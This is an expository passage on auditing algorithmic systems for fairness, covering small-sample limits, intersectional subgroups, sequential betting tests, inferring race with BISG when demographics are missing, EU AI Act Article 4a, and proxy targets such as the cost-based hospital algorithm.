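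*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap beyond what chance could explain. For the 40 people above, the score is zero. With 400 people and the same rates, it would be about eight percentage points. The score is useful for deciding which gaps to fix first because it excludes noise. But it has a serious weakness as a measure of fairness, because subgroups with too little data score the same as subgroups the system treats equally.

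When a result is inconclusive, the organisation can combine several months of data, if the tool hasn't changed, or ask the vendor to combine data from several employers with similar jobs. Until it has enough data, it can send the subgroup's cases to human reviewers, who can correct a visible mistake without a large sample.

### Combinations of attributes

Checking sex and age separately can miss a disparity that affects only some combinations of the two. Suppose 100 people from each of these four subgroups apply for a job.

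| | Recommended under 40 | Recommended 40 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Women | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both sexes | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The tool recommends exactly half of the men, half of the women and half of each age group, but it recommends older women at a quarter of the rate of older men. In 2018 the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues called this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" and developed ways to search for it.

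The search is hard because the number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 59,048 possible subgroups if a subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each one. As Ferrara and colleagues explain, Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so that tiny subgroups with unreliable figures don't dominate. But this also makes serious harm to a small subgroup look minor. A 13-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a gap of about a quarter of a point for 50% of people.

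Multicalibration, which another group proposed the same year, applies the idea to predicted risks. A model is calibrated if, for instance, about 20% of the people to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the condition. Multicalibration requires this to be approximately true within every subgroup in a large collection, including overlapping ones.

Someone auditing a particular model may prefer a more limited search. Sutariya and Petersen's software lets the user set a minimum subgroup size and a maximum number of attributes to combine, and it corrects the results for multiple tests. To limit the number of tests, it compares each subgroup only with people who differ on every attribute that defines it. For example, it compares women under 25 with men of 25 and over. This leaves out younger men and older women, so a gap could come from sex alone, age alone or the combination, and the auditor would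 need a further comparison to find out which.

### Searching for subgroups nobody named

All of these methods work only if someone has recorded the relevant attributes. Subgroup discovery instead looks for groups in the cases themselves, much as Clio does with conversations. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested this on 223,228 chest X-rays in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026).

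Researchers trained a model to detect an enlarged heart. For each image, they combined the model's prediction with a numerical description of the image from a general-purpose AI model, then used clustering software to group similar images. They found the clusters in one set of about 22,000 images and measured the model's performance in another. Using separate sets is essential because a search through thousands of possible groups for the worst result will find some that look bad only by luck.

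The search produced 15 subgroups. Sensitivity in the table is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected.

| | Groups defined by recorded attributes | Discovered subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |

Part of this difference arises because the method uses the model's own predictions to form the clusters. The subgroup with an accuracy of 0.61 consisted mainly of images in which the model had predicted an enlarged heart, so the model caught almost every real case there and wrongly flagged about 98% of the images without one. Without that subgroup, the accuracy range is 0.76 to 0.92, hardly wider than the range for recorded attributes.

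Other subgroups are more informative. In one where a high proportion of patients were men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The 10% is uncertain because it is based on few cases, but even 20% would be poor. The subgroups were linked more strongly to how the X-ray was taken, such as the angle, than to patients' demographics, so a demographic breakdown would have missed much of the pattern.

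Bissoto and colleagues noticed that another subgroup contained many patients with pacemakers. They retrained the model to do better on that subgroup, and its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so this improvement could be due to chance. The researchers couldn't find what the images in some other subgroups had in common, and they suggest sending such cases to a specialist while experts look for an explanation.

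### Why repeating a test raises false alarms

Suppose an employer tests its tool every month on that month's applications, with the usual 1-in-20 threshold. If the tool treats everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

Adding each month's applications to a running total helps, because successive results then share most of their data. But with ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm is still about 19%, because the employer stops at the first significant result and so has ten chances to find one. Someone who keeps checking after every case is certain to get a significant result eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

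*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) makes the same point about monitoring in general. A monitor with a small chance of error at each moment will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs indefinitely. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a guarantee that limits the chance of any error over the whole run.

Repeated tests can also let a bad system pass. deVadoss simulated a system audited 24 times, with changes between audits. About 30% of the versions had a failure rate exactly at the 5% limit, so they shouldn't have passed. When the auditor used the same standard each time, at least one of these versions passed in 23% of the simulations. Halving the permitted chance of error at every new audit cut this to 1%, but only 21% of the acceptable versions then passed, down from 94%. Versions that failed in 8% of cases almost never passed under either rule.

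Some monitoring tools raise false alarms simply because each batch of cases is small. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days in which nothing changed and monitored them with the population stability index, which measures how far the latest data differ from a reference set. With 50 cases a day, the index exceeded its standard alarm threshold on all 30 days. With 200 a day, it did so on fewer than two. The threshold is the same for any sample size, so normal variation in a small batch is enough to exceed it.

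### A test that allows constant checking

A sequential test updates its result after every case, and the analyst can stop at any time. For example, suppose an employer wants an alarm if its tool's failure rate is 15% instead of the permitted 5%. The evidence starts at 1. After each case, the employer multiplies it by how much likelier that result is at a rate of 15% than at 5%:

$$\text{failure: } \frac{0.15}{0.05} = 3 \qquad\qquad \text{success: } \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.895$$

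The employer raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. One possible run looks like this:

| Cases so far | Failures so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 6 | 16.6 |
| 43 | 7 | 39.9 |

The seventh failure triples the evidence from 13.3 to 39.9 and triggers the alarm.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the entire run. If the true failure rate is 5%, each case multiplies the evidence by an average of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 ≈ 1, so the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler had more than a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20, stopping at that point would leave them with more than £1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. This result is Ville's inequality. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold to monitor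 a model's predictions indefinitely.

If the true rate is 15%, the evidence grows, and its average growth per case is easiest to calculate with logarithms:

$$0.15 \ln 3 + 0.85 \ln 0.895 \approx 0.070 \qquad\qquad \frac{\ln 20}{0.070} \approx 43$$

The alarm therefore takes roughly 43 cases. The real average is somewhat higher, because the last failure usually carries the evidence well past 20.

The test would also probably never alert the employer to a failure rate of 8%, even though that is over the limit. At any rate below about 9%, the evidence tends to shrink because the successes outweigh the failures. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by replacing the fixed 15% with an estimate that the test updates from earlier cases.

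A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm when a tool later deteriorates. After 500 cases at a failure rate of 2%, the evidence is so close to zero that a rise to 15% would take more than 600 further cases to trigger an alarm. One solution is to divide the initial £1 between many bets that start at different times. With 1,000 equal bets, the one that starts when the tool deteriorates has to grow to 20,000 times its stake to trigger the alarm, which takes about 140 cases.

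The same approach works for monitoring several subgroups. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that analysts can average this kind of evidence across tests without a separate correction, even if the tests are related. With 30 subgroups, if only one has a problem, its evidence must reach about 600 to bring the average to 20. That takes about 91 cases from that subgroup, instead of the 43 needed to reach 20.

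### Comparing two groups as decisions arrive

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use the same idea to compare groups. The auditor takes one decision from each group and multiplies the evidence by:

$$1 + \lambda\,(Y_1 - Y_2)$$

$Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The auditor must set $\lambda$, the size of the bet, before seeing the two decisions. If both groups have the same approval rate, the average factor is 1 for any bet size, so the 1-in-20 guarantee still holds.

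For the bank that approved 50% of one group and 38% of the other, the best bet is 0.24. Each pair then multiplies the evidence by 1.24 when only the applicant from the first group gets a loan, by 0.76 when only the other applicant does, and by 1 when the decisions match. The evidence takes about 206 pairs on average to reach 20. A real auditor doesn't know the best bet in advance, so the method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after each pair, which takes longer.

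With enough decisions, a test for any difference at all will flag one too small to matter. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, therefore tested whether the gap between men and women exceeded five percentage points. They audited models that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and repeated each audit 20 times. The sequential audit could stop early if it found that the gap did or did not exceed five points, or run out of cases without reaching a conclusion.

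| Data and measure | Real gap (points) | Average cases, sequential | Correct verdicts, sequential | Cases, fixed size | Correct verdicts, fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 4,000 | 100% |
| California, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 4,000 | 100% |
| Adult, high earners identified | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 3,362 | 100% |
| California, high earners identified | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 4,000 | 95% |

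The sequential audit reached the right answer with a twentieth of the cases when the gap was large. When the gap was close to the limit, it saved few cases and usually ended without a verdict. All the incorrect results in the table were inconclusive, but an audit of another model wrongly found a violation in two of its 20 runs.

The comparison makes the fixed-size audit look better than it would in practice. In the third row, that audit used all 3,362 cases from which the real gap was calculated, so it couldn't be wrong. The sequential audit's stopping thresholds also have no exact guarantee, unlike the threshold of 20 in the betting tests.

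An auditor who can see the model's raw scores as well as its final decisions can need fewer cases. For the California selection rates, access to the scores cut the average from 2,349 cases to 708. But using raw scores measures a slightly different gap, and it did not consistently reduce the number of cases needed to compare how many high earners the model identified.

### Choosing the next case from earlier results

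Ordinary tests require the auditor to choose a sampling plan in advance. With a betting test, the auditor can look at the results so far and pick the next case from wherever the system seems weakest, because the guarantee holds as long as the auditor picks each case before seeing its result. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a system that used a language model to extract information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes.

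The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. Without being given the categories, the auditing software used the text of earlier cases to predict where errors were likely, and concentrated on the weak categories. To show that some part of the system was below the 83% target, it needed fewer cases than the plans that fixed the sampling in advance, except one that was designed with the weak categories already known.

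A second experiment used science exam questions and weaknesses that the researchers had planted. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it, while auditors with a fixed plan often passed the flawed systems. Zhou and colleagues stress that a pass shows only that this search found nothing, so its value depends on how good the search was. They also proved that an auditor can fail a system early but can't reliably pass it before checking the planned number of cases.

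Cases chosen this way overrepresent the system's mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate its overall failure rate. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that chooses the queries that most reduce uncertainty about the size of a gap between groups. The method suits an outsider who has to pay for each query.

### How quickly monitoring notices a change

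The delay before an alarm depends heavily on how much the system has deteriorated. deVadoss simulated 2,000 streams of 2,000 cases each, with a failure rate that rose from 2% halfway through. When the rate rose to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after 55 cases on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of the streams, after 490 cases on average. A moderate decline can therefore continue for hundreds of cases before even a well-designed monitor detects it.

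These simulations also assume that the right answer arrives immediately. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and by then a recession may have raised the default rate for everybody. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for this situation. It takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks whether they are concentrated among the loans the model rated riskier. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm when the model loses its ability to distinguish good loans from bad ones, but not when defaults rise generally. A bank that also wants to know whether its predicted default rates are too low needs a separate check.

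## When people's demographic group is unknown

Collecting more cases doesn't help an organisation that can't tell which group each case belongs to. Many operators never asked people for this information, and some aren't allowed to. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) checks lenders for racial discrimination, but non-mortgage lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants their race, as CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains. Health insurers often lack the data for other reasons. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) mention the cost of collecting it and people's fear that revealing their race will lead to discrimination.

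An organisation can ask people directly, survey them later, have a trusted third party hold the answers, or infer people's groups from their names and addresses.

### Asking people

The simplest method is to include an optional question on the application form. Applicants can describe themselves, and the employer can link each answer to a result. The employer should store the answers where neither the tool nor the recruiter can access them. Many people will leave the question blank, as most of the pymetrics applicants did.

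A separate survey can be run after the decision is made, so that the answers cannot affect it. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) considers surveying candidates once hiring has finished. By then, though, candidates may know the result, and those who were rejected may be less willing to respond.

Suppose the bank that approved 50% of one group and 38% of another surveys 1,000 applicants from each. If 60% of approved applicants reply but only 20% of refused ones do, the approval rates among those who reply will be 75% (300 of 400) and 65% (228 of 352). The impact ratio will appear to be 0.86, when it is actually 0.76.

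The bank can correct this by giving more weight to replies from refused applicants, because it knows how many people it refused. But the correction will fail if refused applicants from one group are less willing to reply than those from the other.

### Using a trusted third party

People may be more willing to give their ethnicity to an independent body than to an employer. In the simplest arrangement, the independent body holds each person's group and a record number, receives the employer's decisions, and returns only the totals for each group.

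*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes a more private version for hiring. The third party collects a candidate's answer, turns it into a code and splits the code into two "secret shares". For example, it could split the code 3 into 8 and 5, whose sum, 13, ends in 3. If it picks the 8 at random, neither digit alone reveals anything about the code. The employer and the third party then use the shares to calculate the fairness measures together, without revealing anyone's group to the employer. The system also creates dummy data for people who didn't answer, so the employer can't tell who did.

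This protects the answers but doesn't guarantee people will give them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that accurate results from voluntary data need high response rates. An employer that can't see the data also can't check it for mistakes, and a third party with weak security adds another place the data could leak from.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

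Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six racial and ethnic categories in the US census. The CFPB has used it in its checks on lenders. The calculation has five main steps:

1. Look up the surname in a census list, which gives the share of people with that name in each category.
2. Match the address to a small census area.
3. For each category, find the share of its national population that lives in that area.
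4. Multiply the two shares for each category.
5. Divide each product by the sum of all six, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

If $r$ is the category, $s$ the surname and $g$ the area, the formula is:

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

The CFPB gives the example of someone called Smith in California, using the whole state as the area to keep the arithmetic simple.

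| | Share of Smiths | Share of category living in California | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.4% | 7.9% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.2% | 6.0% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.6% | 27.8% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.6% | 17.5% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.4% | 33.4% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.9% | 7.9% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

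From the surname alone, the probability that this person is Black is 22.2%. Adding the address lowers it to 16.6%, because California has about 12% of US adults but only 6% of Black adults.

The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It would be less accurate if, for instance, Black people called Jones tended to live in particular neighbourhoods.

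The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. Given a random pair of one Black and one non-Black applicant, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The equivalent figure for Native American applicants was only 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. BISG gave 238 of the 248 Native American applicants a probability below 10% of being Native American.

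The test also left out 12% of the original sample, nearly always because the surname wasn't on the census list. This can distort a comparison between groups, because the list omits many minority surnames, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes.

Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *ℓBISG* (2026) estimates probabilities for names that appear on no list. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that language models inferred race from voters' names more accurately than BISG did. The advantage held in Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter files are never posted publicly, so the models probably weren't just recalling the answers.

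### How errors in inferred race bias the gap

A method that is good at inferring race can still give the wrong gap between groups if its mistakes are related to the decisions being analysed. The risk is greatest when analysts use a cut-off, such as counting people as Black only if their estimated probability of being Black is at least 80%. In the CFPB's test, that rule would have identified only 39% of the Black applicants. Those identified would mostly have been people with distinctive surnames or from heavily Black neighbourhoods, whose loan results may differ from those of other Black applicants.

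*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 people from group Y and 30 from group X, and the poorer one has the reverse. The analyst knows only where each person lives.

Suppose the lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for Y and 30% for X, a gap of 40 points. A cut-off of 50% assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to Y and everyone in the poorer one to X, so the measured gap is 100 points.

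The alternative is to weight each person by the probabilities, counting someone in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a Y and 0.3 of an X. This gives the right answer here, but not when the lender treats Xs and Ys in the same neighbourhood differently.

| Lending policy | True gap | Gap using a cut-off | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves X 10 points more often than Y in each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18 |
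| Approves Y 10 points more often than X in each neighbourhood | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The last row reverses the favouritism in one of Chen and colleagues' examples. Weighting treats neighbours as if they all had the same chance of approval, so it attributes some of Y's advantage to X and understates the gap. This is a serious weakness because an auditor would want to catch a lender that favours one group over its neighbours. When the lender favours X, both estimates are too high, so the true gap doesn't always lie between them.

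Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million real mortgage applications, inferring race from location alone. The cut-off method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighting method understated them. A 90% cut-off also left 63% of applicants unclassified.

The CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, and critics argued that the method exaggerated disparities. The CFPB says it uses the probabilities directly, without a cut-off. In Chen and colleagues' mortgage data, that approach would have understated disparities.

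*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a correction that assumes instead that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. McCartan and Fisher report that the correction reduced error by up to 84% in a test on party registration in North Carolina. The assumption is riskier for a screening tool that uses names, because the tool may penalise people whose surnames sound Black or Hispanic more than it penalises others of the same race.

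Kallus and colleagues show that the exact gap usually can't be determined from data of this kind, and recommend reporting every value consistent with the data. Under the policy that favours X, for example, the lender approves 73 of 100 people in the richer neighbourhood and 27 of 100 in the poorer one. If as many of those approvals as possible went to X, its approval rate would be 57% and Y's 43%. If as many as possible went to Y, its rate would be 97% and X's 3%. The neighbourhood figures are therefore consistent with anything from a 14-point advantage for X to a 94-point advantage for Y. More informative data, such as surnames or figures for smaller areas, can narrow the range.

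### Bounds for missing data

The same approach works when some people have reported their group and others haven't. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 applications.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be in X | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Known to be in Y | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Unknown | 500 | 250 | 50% |

Among applicants whose demographic group is known, the impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. The tool also selected applicants whose group is unknown at almost the same rate as the rest, so nothing looks wrong.

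But suppose 100 of the unknown applicants belong to X, the other 400 belong to Y, and the tool selected only 20 of those 100. Then it selected 65 of 200 people from X (32.5%) and 430 of 800 from Y (53.8%), and the true ratio is about 0.60.

If $m$ of the unknown applicants belong to X and the tool selected $k$ of them, X's rate divided by Y's is:

$$\frac{(45+k)/(100+m)}{(450-k)/(900-m)}$$

The analyst can calculate the lowest and highest values across different assumptions about the applicants whose group is unknown. A value above 1 means the tool selected X at the higher rate.

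| Assumption about the 500 unknown applicants | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 belong to X, and the tool selected 30% to 60% of them | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| 100 belong to X | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| Each belongs to X or Y | 0.19 | 2.74 |

Only the widest range needs no further assumptions, but it is too wide to be much use. The narrower ranges are only as good as the evidence for their assumptions, such as a reliable estimate of X's share of all applicants. Following up a random sample of the applicants whose group is unknown would be better than choosing a convenient assumption.

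Reporting what would change the conclusion also helps. If 100 of the unknown applicants belong to X and the tool selected fewer than 38 of them, the overall ratio falls below 0.8. The tool selected 45% of known members of X, so a fairly small difference in selection rate between those who answered and those who didn't would change the conclusion.

A useful report would therefore give the number of unknown applicants and their selection rate, the ratio for known applicants, and the range under each stated assumption. These ranges don't account for chance, so a small sample needs an extra margin. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) adds that an audit should state whether some groups are more likely than others to have missing data. New York City already requires published audits of hiring tools to give the number of people whose category is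 unknown.

In an experiment, Tomar hid group labels in US census data and recorded how often this changed which method for reducing bias an audit recommended. The recommendation changed 37% of the time, compared with 54% when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels and a different random seed. But Tomar hid the labels only while building and adjusting the models, then used all of them to measure the results. A real organisation doesn't have the missing labels for that last step, so the experiment doesn't show that an impact ratio like the 0.90 above is reliable when labels are missing.

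### Privacy against measurement

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits racial discrimination in lending, but the regulation that implements it generally stops lenders from asking about race. This makes it harder to use an applicant's race against them, but it also prevents lenders from measuring whether their decisions disadvantage one race.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that age and gender are not special categories. An employer can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs a specific legal ground to compare ethnic groups. Inferring ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid the restriction, because the result is still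 information about a person's ethnicity.

### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) eased this conflict by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The article, in force since 27 July 2026, allows organisations to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. An earlier provision, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. Providers are organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and high-risk systems include most tools for hiring and credit scoring.

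Article 4a keeps that permission and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that buys a screening tool, and not just its vendor, can now rely on the permission. These additional organisations can use the data only to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

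The processing must be "strictly necessary", so usefulness or convenience isn't enough. All six of these conditions must also hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation controls and documents their access.
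- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

For example, an employer that wants to know whether its tool responds differently to names associated with different ethnic groups could submit invented CVs that differ only in the name. The test doesn't require real applicants' ethnicity, so collecting it would be hard to justify. But the test can't show how the tool treats the employer's actual applicants, who also differ in education and career. An employer that needs to know this has a much stronger argument for using data on real applicants' ethnicity.

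*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the safeguards into practical questions, such as whether logs record every access to the data and whether the organisation can verify its deletions.

The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a vendor from pooling several employers' ethnicity data to study small groups, and it may prevent an employer from giving the data to an outside auditor. Article 4a doesn't define "other parties", so it's unclear whether the ban covers a contractor who works only on the employer's behalf. A third party that collects answers directly from candidates with their consent would rely on a different legal ground, but the consent is valid only if refusing doesn't affect a candidate's chances.

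Deletion also complicates repeated monitoring. An employer may have to delete individual records before next year's check, but it can keep the number of applicants and selections in each group if the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person from the counts.

Article 4a doesn't replace the GDPR, require anyone to answer questions about their ethnicity, or oblige the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for it, but the same regulation postponed that duty. An employer can therefore still avoid learning about a disparity by not collecting the data.

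### Whether to collect the data

The main argument for collecting group data is that removing it from a tool doesn't remove disparities. The pymetrics models didn't use applicants' names, yet researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 positions. They could find it only because some applicants had given their race. The EU regulation treats detecting bias as a substantial public interest for a similar reason, and gives the example of a biased scoring tool that keeps certain groups from getting public permits or services.

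The most serious objection is that the data could be misused. During the Second World War, population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jewish people in the Netherlands. A company's records could also leak, or a manager could use them to discriminate. For this reason, the EU's data protection authorities supported extending the permission but wanted it narrowly limited, according to Abreu Advogados' *opinion on the proposed digital omnibus on ai regulation*. Mondaq reported that they wanted to allow the processing of this data only where the risk from bias was serious enough. The danger is greatest with a permanent file of names and ethnicities, and much smaller with a temporary file that the organisation deletes after counting the people in each group.

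If distrust makes the people with most reason to fear discrimination the least likely to disclose their demographic group, the results will be least reliable for the groups the check is meant to protect. Better encryption may not persuade them to answer. They are more likely to answer if the organisation asks after the decision, explains who will see the answers and publishes what it changed as a result.

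The categories may not fit people either. BISG has one category for all multiracial people, and in the CFPB's test it gave 682 of the 741 multiracial applicants less than a 10% probability of being multiracial. "Asian or Pacific Islander" combines people whom a tool may treat quite differently. Self-report can reduce this problem by letting people choose several categories or use their own words, though the analyst will still have to combine some answers to get groups large enough to compare. Inference gives people no such choice, so it is better suited to estimating results for large groups than to recording an individual's ethnicity.

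## Stating what the system is built to optimise

Even complete data on race and sex won't expose a problem if an organisation checks its system against the wrong outcome. A tool that allocates help by predicting medical bills can be accurate for every patient and every group, so reviewers will find no mistakes in its predictions. It can still send help to the wrong people, because the size of a bill isn't the same as how ill someone is.

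Cost is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. Most predictive systems depend on proxies because health, good work and trustworthiness are hard to measure, while bills, supervisors' ratings and missed payments are already in a database.

### Two patients and one place

Suppose a hospital has one place left on a programme that gives very ill patients extra nursing. A model predicts each patient's medical costs for the next year, and the hospital offers the place to the patient with the highest predicted costs.

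| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 3 | 5 |
| Predicted cost | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Actual cost | $8,000 | $7,000 |

B is sicker than A but costs less, perhaps because B can't easily take time off work to see a specialist. The model predicts both patients' costs to the dollar, so A gets the place. A doctor who checked these two predictions a year later, or an analyst who checked thousands like them, would find no errors. They would notice the fault only if they asked why the hospital ranks patients by cost.

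Ranking by the number of conditions would give the place to B. The hospital could also combine the two goals, with a weight $w$ on cost:

$$\text{score} = w \times (\text{cost in thousands of dollars}) + (1-w) \times (\text{conditions})$$

A scores $3 + 5w$ and B scores $5 + 2w$, so they tie when $w$ is two-thirds. A gets the place if $w$ is higher, and B gets it if $w$ is lower. Data can't settle what $w$ should be, because $w$ expresses how much the hospital cares about saving money compared with treating illness.

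A weight also means little without the units of the quantity it multiplies. With $w$ at 0.5, B wins by 6 to 5.5. If the developers had measured cost in hundreds of dollars, the same weight would have given A the place by 41.5 to 37.5.

### The hospital algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

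The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. The tool did not use race to calculate patients' risk scores. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctor to consider enrolling them if it was above the 55th.

At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers estimated from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

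To test whether a score meant the same thing for both groups, they checked whether this equation held:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

$R$ is the risk score, $Y$ is an outcome, and $E$ is the average. The equation nearly held when $Y$ was the next year's cost. Patients with the median score cost $5,147 on average if they were Black and $4,995 if they were white. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The equation did not hold when $Y$ was the number of chronic conditions.

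Both results can be true because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill these patients are.

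The researchers then simulated removing the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This share appears in the paper's abstract as the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easy to misread as the proportion of Black patients who get help.

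The tool selected far too few Black patients given how much sicker they were on average, but a comparison of selection rates would have suggested that it disadvantaged white patients. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the tool selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was therefore about 0.63, below the four-fifths rule's cutoff of 0.8.

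### How the researchers learned the objective

Outsiders can rarely establish why a commercial tool produces a disparity, but Obermeyer and colleagues could because they had data from a hospital that used the tool. The data included the tool's scores, the insurance claims behind them and the patients' later health records, and the researchers knew what the tool was built to predict. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. A buyer can therefore sometimes let outsiders examine a tool without the seller's help.

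The industry had not hidden its use of cost, either. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted spending. Specialists could have known the target for three years before Obermeyer and colleagues published its effect on Black patients. So besides naming the target, someone has to compare it with what it stands in for, separately for each group.

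### What a different target achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. They kept a third of the data out of training and tested each model on it. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients' share of the group |
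|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

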